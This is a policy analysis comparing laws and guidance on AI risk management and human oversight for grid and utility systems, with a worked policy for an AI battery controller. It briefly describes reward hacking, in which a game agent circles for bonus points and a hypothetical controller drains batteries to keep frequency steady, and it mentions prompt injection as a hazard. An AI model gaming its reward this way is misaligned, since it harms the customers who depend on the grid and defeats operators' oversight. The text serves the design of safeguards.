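A risk management policy is a company's instructions to its own staff. For the battery controller, it would set the largest change in output the model may order and the tests the model must pass, and it would name the person who can take the model out of service. Three other documents overlap with the policy, and companies sometimes offer one of them in its place.

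A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms, and often have to satisfy a regulator before operation starts. A policy can require a 90-day trial of the battery controller without giving evidence that 90 days is enough, but a safety case would have to include that evidence.

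A cybersecurity plan deals with attackers. NERC's CIP standards already require grid companies to have several such plans. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* notes that the draft's examples include power grids that use AI to balance loads. Such a plan could stop an intruder from tampering with the battery controller's training data, but it would not stop a model no one has tampered with from emptying the batteries before the evening peak.

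An impact assessment examines who a system might harm, often with a focus on legal rights. The EU AI Act requires one from some deployers but exempts critical infrastructure. The exemption is easy to defend for a battery controller. It is harder to defend for the wildfire shut-off model, whose recommendations could lead to repeated power cuts for the same rural households, some of which rely on medical equipment. An assessment would reveal that pattern, and the policy would then have to include the company's response.

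### Montana and Ohio

Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) sets out the duty in two sentences and requires the deployer to develop a policy "after deploying the system". The act sets no deadline, so a company could run the battery controller for a year before writing one. It is hard to see why the legislature chose "after", since the most useful parts of a policy are the tests and limits that come before the controller sends its first order to a battery.

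The policy must be "reasonable" and must consider a recognised framework for managing AI risk. A company has to read the framework and think about it, but may then reject most of its advice. The reasonableness requirement is stronger. Courts use that standard in negligence cases to compare what a company did with what a careful company would have done. A judge might well find a policy without any testing unreasonable, but that ruling would probably come after an accident.

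Montana also accepts "a plan prepared under federal requirements" as compliance, and the sentence does not limit this to plans about AI. A grid company could argue that the emergency plan it already has under NERC's EOP-011 standard is enough. The text allows that reading, but the better one is that the federal plan must address the AI system's risks, because otherwise most large grid companies would have complied before the act existed.

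The Ohio General Assembly's bill is worded more strictly. Whoever implements or operates the AI system must "implement" a policy, not just develop one, before deployment or within a reasonable period afterwards. The policy must conform to all applicable federal regulations and to a recognised framework. Cape (2025), in *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, expected public bodies that let AI control critical facilities to bear the cost of developing, adopting and implementing a policy. These bodies could include city waterworks. The bill may never take effect, though. FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, lists the committee report of 10 June 2026 as the last action, and unfinished Ohio bills lapse when the two-year session ends in December.

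Neither text names an authority that receives the policy or sets a penalty for not having one. Nobody outside the company needs to see the policy until something goes wrong. After a blackout, an injured customer's lawyer could demand it, and a court might treat its absence as evidence of negligence. Insurers and lenders might ask for it earlier. These pressures are real but work best on companies that already worry about being sued.

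A state agency in Ohio could not easily fill the gap by prescribing what a policy contains. The bill's main rule bars agencies from restricting lawful computing unless the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling governmental interest (Fleeson, 2025, *Bill Analysis*). The bill counts the continued and reliable operation of critical infrastructure as such an interest, so an agency could try to set requirements, but it would have to be ready to defend each one as narrow enough.

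### The European Union

The European Commission's *Article 9*, the online text of the EU AI Act's article on risk management as of July 2026, is much more specific. It defines risk management as a "continuous iterative process" that lasts for a high-risk system's whole life. The developer first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then estimates how serious they are, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. Once the system is in service, the developer adds any risks that appear in the data it collects from customers, then adopts measures against the identified risks.

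The developer must first remove or reduce each risk through design as far as technically feasible, then control whatever it cannot remove. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A warning in the manual about sudden reversals would not be enough if the developer could have built the battery controller so that it could not reverse every battery at once.

Article 9 also requires the developer to test the system before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. This prevents a company from deciding what counts as a pass after it has seen the results. The developer must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The article gives no figure for acceptable risk, so a developer that sells battery software and a town that depends on it may disagree about how much is acceptable.

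The duty falls on the developer and covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. For example, the developer can state in the instructions how many people are needed to watch the AI systems, but it cannot hire them if a grid company leaves one operator to watch six systems overnight. Montana and Ohio place their duty on the company that runs the system, which knows its grid and staffing but may know little about how the model works. A good rule would require something of both the developer and the company running the system.

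For most infrastructure systems, the developer also checks its own compliance, without an outside certifier. National authorities can later demand the documents and order a product off the market. The Act as adopted in 2024 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the high-risk duties. None of these rules apply to infrastructure systems before December 2027.

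### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists energy supply and drinking water production among the areas where AI can be "high-impact", meaning it may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. For such systems, Article 34 requires a risk management plan, user protection, human oversight, records and a plan for explaining the AI's results.

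The science ministry has supplied some of the details. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a documented programme that runs from design to retirement, with written policies, accountable roles, regular review and updates based on lessons from incidents. The act lets the minister recommend these details to companies but not impose them. The same details apply to waterworks and to software that screens job applicants, so they don't cover grid frequency, chlorine levels or how fast a pump may change speed.

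Of the four laws and bills, only South Korea's requires companies to make any part of the plan public. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, companies must post the plan's key elements on their premises or website, along with the names and contact details of the people who oversee the AI. They may leave out trade secrets, and must keep their supporting documents for five years. Under the draft decree, the published part included the company's risk policies and organisational structure, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*.

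But the ministry's guidance narrows the duty. For electricity and drinking water, it covers only fully automated supply. It also leaves out companies that use AI within their own business. If a Korean grid company bought the battery controller, the developer or reseller would write the plan, and the grid company would be the "user" whom the plan protects. The households that might lose power would not count as users. The ministry has also promised to investigate only serious matters, such as deaths, for at least a year. After that it can order a company to correct a breach, but the act caps fines at 30 million won (about $20,000), a very small sum for a power company.

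| | Montana act | Ohio bill | EU AI Act | South Korea's act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Deployer | Whoever implements or operates the AI | Developer | Developer or seller, under ministry guidance |
| When | After deployment, no deadline | Before deployment or a reasonable time after | Before sale, then for the system's whole life | From design to retirement |
| Required quality | "Reasonable"; considers a framework | Conforms to federal rules and a framework | Follows the steps and tests in Article 9 | Written plan; details only recommended |
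| Who checks it | Nobody named | Nobody named | The developer, then national authorities | The ministry; key parts are public |
| If there is none | No stated penalty | No stated penalty | Fines, or removal from the market | Corrective order, small fines |

### The frameworks that the laws point to

Montana and Ohio leave most of a policy's content to outside frameworks, so their duties can be only as demanding as those frameworks. Both name NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework first, which is voluntary and applies to any kind of AI. It has four functions. Under "govern", a company decides who is responsible and how much risk it will accept. "Map" means describing a particular system, its setting and the people it could harm. "Measure" covers testing and tracking, and "manage" covers choosing what to do about each risk and planning for failure. "Govern" applies to all of a company's work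 on AI risk, while the company can apply the other three to a particular system at a particular stage.

For the battery controller, mapping should uncover the possible 3,000 MW swing, and measuring should estimate how likely it is. Managing would include limiting the model's orders, and governing would make a particular director answerable for that limit. The framework organises the work sensibly, but it sets no maximum error rate or minimum trial length, because NIST wrote it for chatbots and cancer scanners as well as power grids. Two companies could follow it carefully and set limits that differ by a factor of ten. Ohio's use of "conforms" therefore sets a weaker standard than it appears to, because a company can hardly fail to conform to advice that lets it choose the numbers.

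In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the current US administration's name for AI in general. The draft keeps the four functions. Montana and Ohio both refer to the "latest version" of the AI framework, so once NIST finishes the new one, it will presumably replace the old one in both texts despite its new name, without a vote in either legislature. This keeps the law current, but it also lets a federal agency change a state duty.

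Both texts also refer to an "ISO/IEC 4200" standard for AI. They almost certainly mean ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. The misprint matters little, because both texts accept any other recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct any problems found. An outside auditor can certify that it meets these requirements, so "conforms" has a clearer meaning here than with NIST's framework. However, the certificate covers only how the organisation manages AI and does not show that a particular battery controller is safe.

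NIST has begun work on a profile that would apply its framework to critical infrastructure. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) name requirements that general AI guidance tends to skip, including deterministic behaviour (the same inputs always produce the same output) and graceful degradation (a system in trouble loses performance gradually instead of collapsing). They also want fail-safe operation and rigorous testing. Their examples include plant monitoring that detects when conditions leave the range in which engineers have verified the AI, and software that keeps a system stable, with performance guarantees that others can verify.

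A profile with that content would provide a specific standard for judging whether a policy is "reasonable" under Montana's wording or "conforms" under Ohio's. NIST is still planning the profile and does not appear to have published a draft. On its *Concept Note* page, NIST invites companies, regulators and researchers to join a group that will comment on the work.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

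*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) contains the most practical advice so far. It comes from nine security agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart. Its four principles are voluntary, and the last covers oversight and failsafes.

The first principle, understanding AI, includes a long table of hazards. Some, such as prompt injection (text that tricks a language model into following an attacker's instructions), are familiar from office software. Others concern the operation of plants and grids. A model may drift, becoming less accurate as conditions move away from its training data. It may raise false alarms that distract operators, or staff may rely on it so much that they lose the skill to run equipment by hand. CISA and its partners recommend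 training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

The agencies also warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The switching assistant only drafts orders, so its use is consistent with this warning if the operator really does decide. Language models have improved a great deal since December 2025, but the agencies objected because a model can invent a plausible falsehood. A grid company would need evidence from its own switching orders before concluding that this no longer mattered.

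Under the second principle, a company should consider whether it needs AI at all. The agencies suggest comparing the AI with established technology on safety, cost, complexity and performance. Their worked example is a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with measurable targets of 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs. A grid company that wanted the battery controller would have to compare it with the automatic generation control it already has, which is easier to check. If the model only saved a little battery wear, the company might decide to keep its existing system.

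The same principle applies to suppliers. A buyer should find out where AI sits inside a product, whether the product works without a constant internet connection, and who can turn the AI features off. The contract should require the supplier to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment where no person is in the loop. The battery controller directly contradicts this advice, so its policy would need to include a good justification for the departure.

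Under the third principle, on governance and testing, senior leaders, engineers and cybersecurity staff should share the work, with clear roles and regular audits. Tests should start on equipment built for testing, move to realistic systems with real hardware, and reach the live plant only after the AI has passed enough earlier tests. Companies should also set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. The agencies say current international AI standards mostly suit office computing. That is a reason not to rely too much on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a control room.

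### A policy for the battery controller

The figures in this invented policy suit the 50,000 MW example grid and would be wrong for a smaller one.

1. Hazards. The model could reverse all the batteries at once, drain them before the evening peak, or act on a frozen frequency reading. It could also overreact to its own effect on frequency, so that power swings back and forth. A faulty update or an intruder could cause any of these.
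2. Operating limits. A separate conventional program, the limiter, checks every order before it reaches a battery. It lets total battery output change by at most 150 MW every four seconds. It also keeps that total within 450 MW of what the old control program would have ordered. The limits do not apply to the batteries' built-in response to frequency. At 5 pm the batteries must hold at least 3,000 megawatt-hours, enough for two hours at full output.
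3. Tests before use. Engineers run the model on a year of past data, then on simulated emergencies that include the loss of the largest power station, a stuck meter and a grid with half its usual inertia. They next connect it to real battery equipment in a laboratory. For 90 days it calculates orders that no battery receives. It then controls 150 MW for a month before it controls the rest. The company sets the pass marks before each stage begins.
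4. Monitoring for drift. A program compares each day's readings with the range that the tests covered. If more than 1 percent fall outside it, or if area control error stays worse than the old program's record for a week, the model engineer investigates within two working days. A retrained model counts as a new model and repeats the tests.
5. Named roles. The director of grid operations answers for the policy. The shift supervisor may withdraw the model without asking anyone. A reviewer who does not report to the director checks the policy every six months and after each incident. An appendix gives names, deputies and telephone numbers.
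6. Incident reporting. The shift supervisor records every withdrawal and every blocked order before the shift ends. The company tells the developer within 24 hours, and tells its reliability coordinator at once if the incident disturbed the grid. The developer has 24 hours to warn the company if the same model misbehaves for another customer.
7. Withdrawal. The old control program takes over automatically if the model reaches the 450 MW limit, misses two rounds of orders or loses a valid frequency reading. The supervisor also withdraws it on suspicion. It returns only after the director and the reviewer have signed a written explanation.

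The limiter provides most of the protection. Suppose the model suddenly orders the 3,000 MW swing from full discharge to full charge. Without a limiter, frequency would start to fall at 0.45 Hz per second. The limiter lets the first round move the batteries by only 150 MW, so frequency starts to fall at about 0.02 Hz per second. After three rounds, the batteries are 450 MW from where they should be. The fourth order, twelve seconds after the first bad one, would cross the limit, so the old program takes over before anyone in the control room has had time to act. If governors respond as in the earlier example, they hold frequency about 0.03 Hz below normal, which customers would not notice.

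A slow limit would also hold the model back in a real emergency, when the grid needs the batteries quickly. The policy therefore exempts the batteries' built-in response, which is conventional and acts on frequency directly. Without this exemption, the limit could make the grid less safe.

Even if the 90-day trial produces no dangerous orders, it is limited evidence that the controller is safe. At one round of orders every four seconds, the trial covers 1,944,000 rounds. A rule of thumb in statistics is that after n rounds without a failure, one can be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n, here about one in 650,000. The controller issues nearly 7.9 million rounds a year, so a perfect trial is still compatible with about twelve dangerous orders a year. This calculation overstates what the trial shows, because it assumes that the rounds are independent, when each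 closely resembles the one before. A trial that runs from March to May also doesn't test the controller in an August heatwave.

A developer that relied on testing alone would thus struggle to meet a strict "probabilistic threshold" under Article 9. A limit enforced outside the model is easier to defend because engineers can check the limiter without understanding the model. They still have to do that check, and to make sure that one faulty frequency meter cannot send bad readings to both the limiter and the model.

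Incident reporting is the clause with the least settled practice. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people, and its list of future work includes information sharing and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. Until someone settles those responsibilities, a grid company would have to write them into its purchase contract, and a small utility buying from a large software firm may not get the terms it wants.

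### What a company could leave out

A Montana company that wanted to do as little as possible could wait until a few months after switching on the battery controller, then write three pages that describe the system, report that managers have considered the NIST framework, mention "model error and cyberattack" as risks and promise appropriate monitoring. It could leave out every number in the policy above. It could also leave out the tests, because the duty begins after deployment, and any way to turn the model off, because the legislature deleted a shutdown clause from the bill. The only limit is that the policy must be "reasonable", and no one is responsible for judging that before an accident.

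Ohio's bill would make this somewhat harder. NIST's framework includes having a way to disengage a system that behaves outside its intended use, so a company without one could not easily claim that its policy conforms. But the company could still satisfy most of the framework by listing general promises under the four functions. The bill would also let it use "any other nationally or internationally recognized" framework, so it could choose the least demanding one.

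Under the EU AI Act, a developer must test the system and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It could still set lenient thresholds and accept the risk by its own standards, at least until an authority reviewed them. Article 9 also does not cover the grid company's side of the worked policy, such as who is on shift and who may withdraw the model without asking permission, although the Act's separate rules on human oversight cover part of it. In South Korea, a plan could follow every recommended heading without setting any operating limit.

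A law can require companies to set numerical limits for their AI systems without specifying the limits itself. Montana, for example, could require a policy before deployment that states the system's operating limits, the results of its tests and the conditions for withdrawing it, and could have companies file it with the state's utility regulator. There is a fair argument for keeping specific figures out of these laws, since a legislature cannot know whether 150 MW is the right limit, the right limit changes with the grid, and a figure in a statute could stay there for twenty years. For a company that already manages its AI well, the extra cost of the policy would be small.

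A document listing every limit could be useful to an attacker, which is a good reason to keep the figures out of the public version, much as South Korea lets companies withhold trade secrets. The regulator could still read the figures in confidence.

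## What human oversight requires

A duty of human oversight requires a person to take part while the system is in use. Laws and guidance use the phrase for different arrangements, from approving every command in advance to reading the logs once a year, so a company has to check which one a rule requires. The example policy for the battery controller lets a shift supervisor withdraw the model at any time but leaves most routine monitoring to software.

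### Three forms of oversight

Forms of human oversight differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Under approval before action, often called "human in the loop", an output has no effect until a person agrees to it, so a switching order waits if the operator is on the telephone. Under supervision with veto, or "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the order goes ahead during the call. Under review afterwards, a person studies the record of what the system did and can change only what it does next.

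The design of a screen can obscure which form of oversight an operator has. If a program displays a proposed order and carries it out after ten minutes unless someone objects, the operator has a veto, because silence counts as consent, though it may look like an approval step. Similarly, an operator who approves tomorrow's battery schedule at 6 pm has not approved any departures the model is allowed to make from it overnight.

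All three forms depend on the person's information, time, competence and authority. Approval is the most demanding, because the person has to judge every output. An operator checking the switching assistant's draft needs the network diagram and the current state of the line from a source other than the assistant. Otherwise, the operator may check the draft against the same misreading that produced it. The operator also needs enough time to read every step and enough skill to have written the order alone. The operator has little practical authority to reject a draft if a manager complains each time a repair crew has to wait.

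A supervisor with a veto has to notice when something is going wrong, without judging each output. For the battery controller, a useful display would show the charge left and the batteries' actual output next to what the old control program would have ordered. The supervisor must be able to notice a failure, decide what to do and act before it causes harm. The supervisor also has to know how the grid will behave once the model is shut off, and must be able to stop the model without first calling a director.

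Review afterwards can take days, but it needs a complete record, including the readings the model received and the version that was running. The work suits an engineer or statistician better than a control room operator. The reviewer needs the power to tighten a limit or withdraw the model, because a reviewer who can only report to the manager who bought the system has little influence.

Review can also catch failures that approval would miss. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI in state infrastructure, retells the case of a program trained to score points in a boat-racing game. The program learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses because this scored more than winning the race. Similarly, a battery controller trained with a reward for steady frequency might keep frequency almost perfect all afternoon by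 using up the charge the grid needs in the evening. Each order would look sensible to an operator asked to approve it, and the mistake would show only over several hours.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The developer builds some into the product and identifies others for the deployer to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a recommendation despite signs that it is wrong.

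The article does not choose among the three forms for infrastructure, although the power to reverse an output or stop the system amounts to a veto. It does require approval for one use, remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces), where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU's legislators could have written a similar rule for power grids but did not. The developer of the battery controller could reasonably argue that, because the controller sends a round of orders every four seconds, effective oversight consists of firm limits, a good display and a way to stop the model.

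Under Article 26, the deployer, here the grid company, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system according to the developer's instructions, suspend it if it may endanger people, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace.

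Article 26 does not explicitly require that operators have enough time for oversight, though "support" might include it. A company could assign six AI systems to one trained operator with full authority to stop any of them, and claim to comply. A regulator could object that nobody can oversee six systems effectively at once, but the word "effectively" comes from Article 14, which binds the developer. The developer could close this gap by stating in its instructions how many systems one person may watch. For infrastructure, both articles start to apply in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules.

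### The joint guidance and NERC

Under the fourth principle of the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies, humans are ultimately responsible for physical safety. The guidance distinguishes AI that advises from AI that acts. Recommendations should go through the company's existing process for approving changes. This suits the switching assistant well because its drafts can go through the procedure the control room already uses to check switching orders.

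For AI that influences control directly, the agencies advise caution because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". Where AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or changes in the plant's state to determine when a person must step in. For the battery controller, this could mean that the model runs alone within a narrow band and needs an operator's approval to go outside it. The operator would then approve a few unusual orders a week and ignore the routine ones.

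The guidance also says companies should log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity that nobody could confuse with a human user or another machine, so that an investigator can tell who gave an order. CISA and the other agencies also want companies to know how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real problems. The battery controller runs through 21,600 rounds a day. If two of them are dangerous and a monitoring program wrongly flags 1 percent of the normal ones, the operator receives about 216 false alarms a day along with the two real ones, which would make the monitor nearly useless even though it is right 99 percent of the time. The agencies add that tools for explaining a model's decisions may not yet be good enough for operational technology.

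In a November 2024 white paper, NERC said that the operator should have the final input. That was easy to accept when nearly all the AI in control rooms produced forecasts and advice. A literal reading would rule out the battery controller and would be stricter than the industry's treatment of automatic generation control. A reading closer to existing practice is that the operator has the final say on whether the controller runs and within what limits.

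### SB 833 and the state agencies

California's Senate Bill 833 started from the principle that a human should approve an AI system's actions before it takes them. The bill applied to state agencies that run or oversee critical infrastructure, such as the Department of Water Resources, which runs pumps and hydroelectric plants. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote both this bill and SB 1011. His office's *Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI* quotes him describing SB 833 as "putting a human in the loop".

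CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) reproduces the July 2025 version of the bill. That version required a person to monitor each AI system in real time and approve any plan or action before the system carried it out. It also required each agency to put at least one employee in charge of oversight. That employee would take yearly training developed by the state's Department of Technology and assess the agency's AI systems every year, checking for risks including mass casualties and property damage above $500,000. The department would receive a summary.

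An exception allowed the agency to replace approval with periodic review if its oversight staff found approval "substantially disruptive" to the AI system's operation. An earlier version had exempted only existing systems that a pause would destabilise. The Assembly privacy committee defended the new wording as flexibility that agencies needed. Fast systems did need some exception, but this one depended on disruption to the AI and did not mention danger to the infrastructure. An agency that had bought a program to save time could say that any wait for approval disrupted the program. The bill did not require anyone outside the agency to agree, or specify how often reviews had to take place.

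Real-time monitoring would have continued under the exception, but the bill did not specify that the person watching could stop the system. An agency using a fast controller could have complied by paying someone to watch a screen and checking the logs at intervals of its own choosing. There was also some reason to doubt that agencies would judge their own systems strictly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that all 198 state bodies that answered a survey about high-risk automated decision systems had reported having none, which it found hard to reconcile with how widely agencies used AI. The survey's definition covered decisions on matters such as housing, credit and health care, so the responses are weak evidence about dams or pumps, but they suggest that agencies read such definitions in their own favour.

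The Senate passed the bill 37–0 in June 2025, and the Assembly privacy committee approved it 15–0 in July, after McNerney removed a scheme for reporting AI incidents that technology companies had opposed. The Office of Emergency Services alone expected to spend $4.6 million in the first year, partly on six new posts, and the Assembly's fiscal analysis estimated that all agencies together could spend tens of millions of dollars a year. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, six weeks after the deadline for agencies to have their oversight in place.

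### SB 1011 as introduced

By February 2026, SB 833 had been stuck in the Assembly for months. *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) described SB 1011 as McNerney's second try. The new bill moved the duties from state agencies to electric and gas utilities and made them much heavier.

The bill would have required a utility to give affected unions and employees at least 180 days' notice before using the switching assistant if it materially affected anyone's duties, training or staffing. The utility would also have had to file a safety plan with a state regulator and give the unions a copy. The assistant would then have run in "staging mode" for 18 months, or another period set by the regulator, while people audited and approved every change.

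Under the bill, once the assistant was in live use, a person would have to approve every output, and the utility would have to log everything the assistant did. Qualified staff would have to be able to change or override its output. A licensed engineer would have to approve any output that amounted to an engineering decision, which the bill defined as one that California's licensing law already requires a licensed engineer to make or review. A new setting for a protective relay might well qualify, but an ordinary switching order probably would not, since control room operators prepare those without an engineer's licence.

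According to CalMatters' *SB 1011* (2026), a utility had 24 hours to report an event in which a high-risk system had contributed to certain harms, including an outage for more than 500 customers, and 30 days to submit an analysis of the cause. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications pointed out that the 24-hour limit might be looser than the rules utilities already follow. Utilities must notify the state's Public Utilities Commission of deaths, hospitalisations and some other serious incidents within two working hours, or four hours outside working time.

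The bill also barred a utility from deploying a high-risk system that would eliminate the jobs of certain engineering, mapping and technical employees until the utility had exhausted the options for retraining or moving them.

The 18-month trial had one clear advantage over the 90 days in the worked policy, because it would include at least one whole summer and one whole winter. It would still be modest statistical evidence. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, 18 months without a failure supports 95 percent confidence only that failures happen less than about twice a year. Developers also often release several versions of a language model in 18 months, so a utility would have to either go live with an old model or argue that a newer one did not need a fresh trial.

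The battery controller could not have operated under this version of the bill, which required approval of every output and prohibited high-risk systems that could independently execute actions or update records. SB 1011 had no exception like SB 833's for cases where approval was too disruptive, even though it covered the equipment that most needed one.

### The amendments

The energy committee heard the bill on 13 April 2026 and proposed instead that the Public Utilities Commission write standards for AI and that utilities file plans showing how they complied. It also wanted to remove the California Energy Commission from the bill, which had assigned it to supervise publicly owned utilities although it had no experience regulating utility safety. A week later, the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1011* (2026) already described the bill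 as requiring the Public Utilities Commission to adopt standards.

GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) shows the wording that senators added in April and deleted in May. The April version directed the commission to set requirements for human review of AI that acted without an approval step, of recommendations that a utility had configured to take effect automatically, and of anything that could foreseeably injure someone or cut off service. Reviewers had to have expertise in the area concerned and enough information, time and data to evaluate the output. They had to be free to reject, change or postpone it without facing negative consequences, and no workflow, performance target or operational pressure could make rejection "functionally impractical".

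These conditions were the most careful account of human oversight in any of the California texts, and they improved on the EU's in one respect by expressly requiring time. The last condition would also have applied to the manager who complains whenever a crew has to wait. The May amendments deleted all these conditions. Instead of using the April list of systems, the commission would require human review and approval for any use of AI that was "high risk, safety sensitive, or would have a material operational impact", and would decide which uses met that description.

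The May version still included a duty to employ enough people for "meaningful" review, but let the commission decide how many were enough. The commission could also have restored the deleted conditions, since the bill set only the minimum contents of the commission's standards. The commission would have had until 1 January 2028 to adopt the standards, and could have prohibited a model that it found would harm safety, reliability or affordability. Publicly owned electric utilities and community choice aggregators (local bodies that buy power for residents) would have had to adopt policies consistent with the standards.

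Three committees passed SB 1011, by 13–3 in April, 7–2 a week later and 5–2 in May. Only Republicans voted against it, whereas no senator had voted against SB 833. The full Senate never voted on SB 1011. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) records that the Senate moved it to the inactive file on 28 May at McNerney's request. California's legislature cannot pass ordinary bills after the end of August in an even-numbered year, so both of McNerney's bills would have to start again in a new session.

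### The case for the bill and the case against

Senator McNerney argued that AI could make California's grid more efficient and speed up wildfire response, but that without oversight its errors could destroy equipment, cut off power to thousands of residents or endanger lives. AI should support human decisions, not replace them. McNerney also wanted to protect power-sector workers from mass job losses.

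Six labour organisations sponsored the bill, including the state's union federation, a union of engineers and scientists, and three locals of the Utility Workers Union. They have an obvious interest in the notice period and the limits on layoffs, and an opponent could fairly say that these employment rules belong in a different bill. But staffing and safety are hard to separate completely, because a utility that lays off the people who understand its network maps will have nobody left who can check an AI system's changes to them. That is a stronger argument for a duty to keep enough qualified reviewers than for a general limit on layoffs.

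The municipal utilities' association complained that the original bill's exclusions protected office software but not the programs that utilities use to manage the grid. Its phrase "de-facto ban" was accurate for anything that acts by itself, including conventional equipment such as reclosers, but exaggerated for advisory tools. A utility could have used the switching assistant after the trial, and its operators would have kept approving orders much as they do now.

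Even for advisory tools, though, the delay would have had a drawback. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026), early results suggest that AI tools for preventing wildfires have reduced the number of fires that utility equipment starts, and that AI cameras alert emergency crews sooner. If such a tool works, keeping it in staging for 18 months denies the public its full benefit for at least one fire season. A regulator with the power to shorten the period could weigh that loss against the risk of relying on an untested model.

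Opposition continued after the duties moved to the utilities commission. The California Chamber of Commerce said that even the new definition of an AI model was so broad that it probably covered outage management, power plant controls and other systems that utilities had used for decades. Other opponents doubted that the commission was equipped to regulate AI. The Southern California Public Power Authority objected that public utilities would have to write a policy even if they used no AI, and that the bill would extend the commission's power over utilities that answer to local elected officials. The paperwork objection is reasonable but minor, since a utility without AI could write a very short policy. The phrase "de-facto ban" no longer applied, because the commission could have allowed different forms of review for different systems. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses expected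 that the commission might have to decide case by case, and estimated its costs in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

### The speed test

Whether approval can work depends partly on how many decisions there are and partly on how long each can wait. The workload is easy to calculate:

hours of checking per hour = outputs per hour × minutes per check / 60

Volume alone can make human approval meaningless, even when no single decision is urgent. If the switching assistant produces 40 drafts a day and an operator needs ten minutes to check each one, checking takes 6 hours 40 minutes a day, or 3 hours 20 minutes per twelve-hour shift. That is a lot of work, but the operators no longer have to write the orders themselves, and a draft for the next morning can wait ten minutes. At 200 drafts a day, checking would take more than 33 hours, and having one operator on duty at all times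 would no longer be enough to do it properly.

The battery controller sends 900 rounds of orders an hour. If an operator could check a round in ten seconds, which is optimistic for orders to a whole fleet of batteries, checking them all would take two and a half hours of work every hour. A company could hire three people to share the work, but each order would still reach the batteries ten seconds late, after the model had calculated two more. If the grid's frequency were swinging up and down every twenty seconds, an order that was correct when the model calculated it and that an operator had approved would arrive when the grid needed the opposite, and could make the swing worse.

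A veto does not solve this, because a sudden reversal of all the batteries could trigger automatic power cuts before an operator understood what the screen was showing. Having the model drain the batteries slowly would help.

Review afterwards comes too late to prevent the first accident, and it can easily miss the signs of one. If one round in 10,000 goes wrong, about two go wrong each day. An engineer who reads a random 1 percent of the rounds has about a 2 percent chance of seeing a bad one each day, and a roughly even chance over a month. The engineer would do better to start with rounds where the limiter blocked an order or the model differed most from the old control program.

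Most of the protection against fast failures therefore has to be in place before they start. NERC takes the same view of sudden swings in data centres' demand. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects from Large Load* (2026) describes a voluntary guideline, published in May, for owners of large loads and the makers of their equipment as well as grid companies. The guideline is not about AI in control rooms, but a grid operator has the same few seconds to respond whether a data centre or a battery controller caused the disturbance.

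| Layer of control | Time available | Oversight that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | About a tenth of a second | Engineers approve the settings beforehand and study each operation afterwards |
| Frequency control, including the battery controller | Seconds | Limits set beforehand, a veto for slow failures, review of unusual rounds |
| Dispatch | About five minutes | Approval of the whole solution, or a veto |
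| Switching, including the switching assistant | Minutes to hours | Approval of each order |
| Planning | Hours to days | Approval, with time for a second opinion |

Dispatch is the borderline case. An operator can approve a new solution every five minutes, as some grid companies require, but on a grid the size of ERCOT's each solution may contain targets for hundreds of power stations, so the operator is approving a summary and a list of warnings. This can still catch a gross error, such as a large plant suddenly ordered to zero, but a law that counted it as human approval of each target would be inaccurate.

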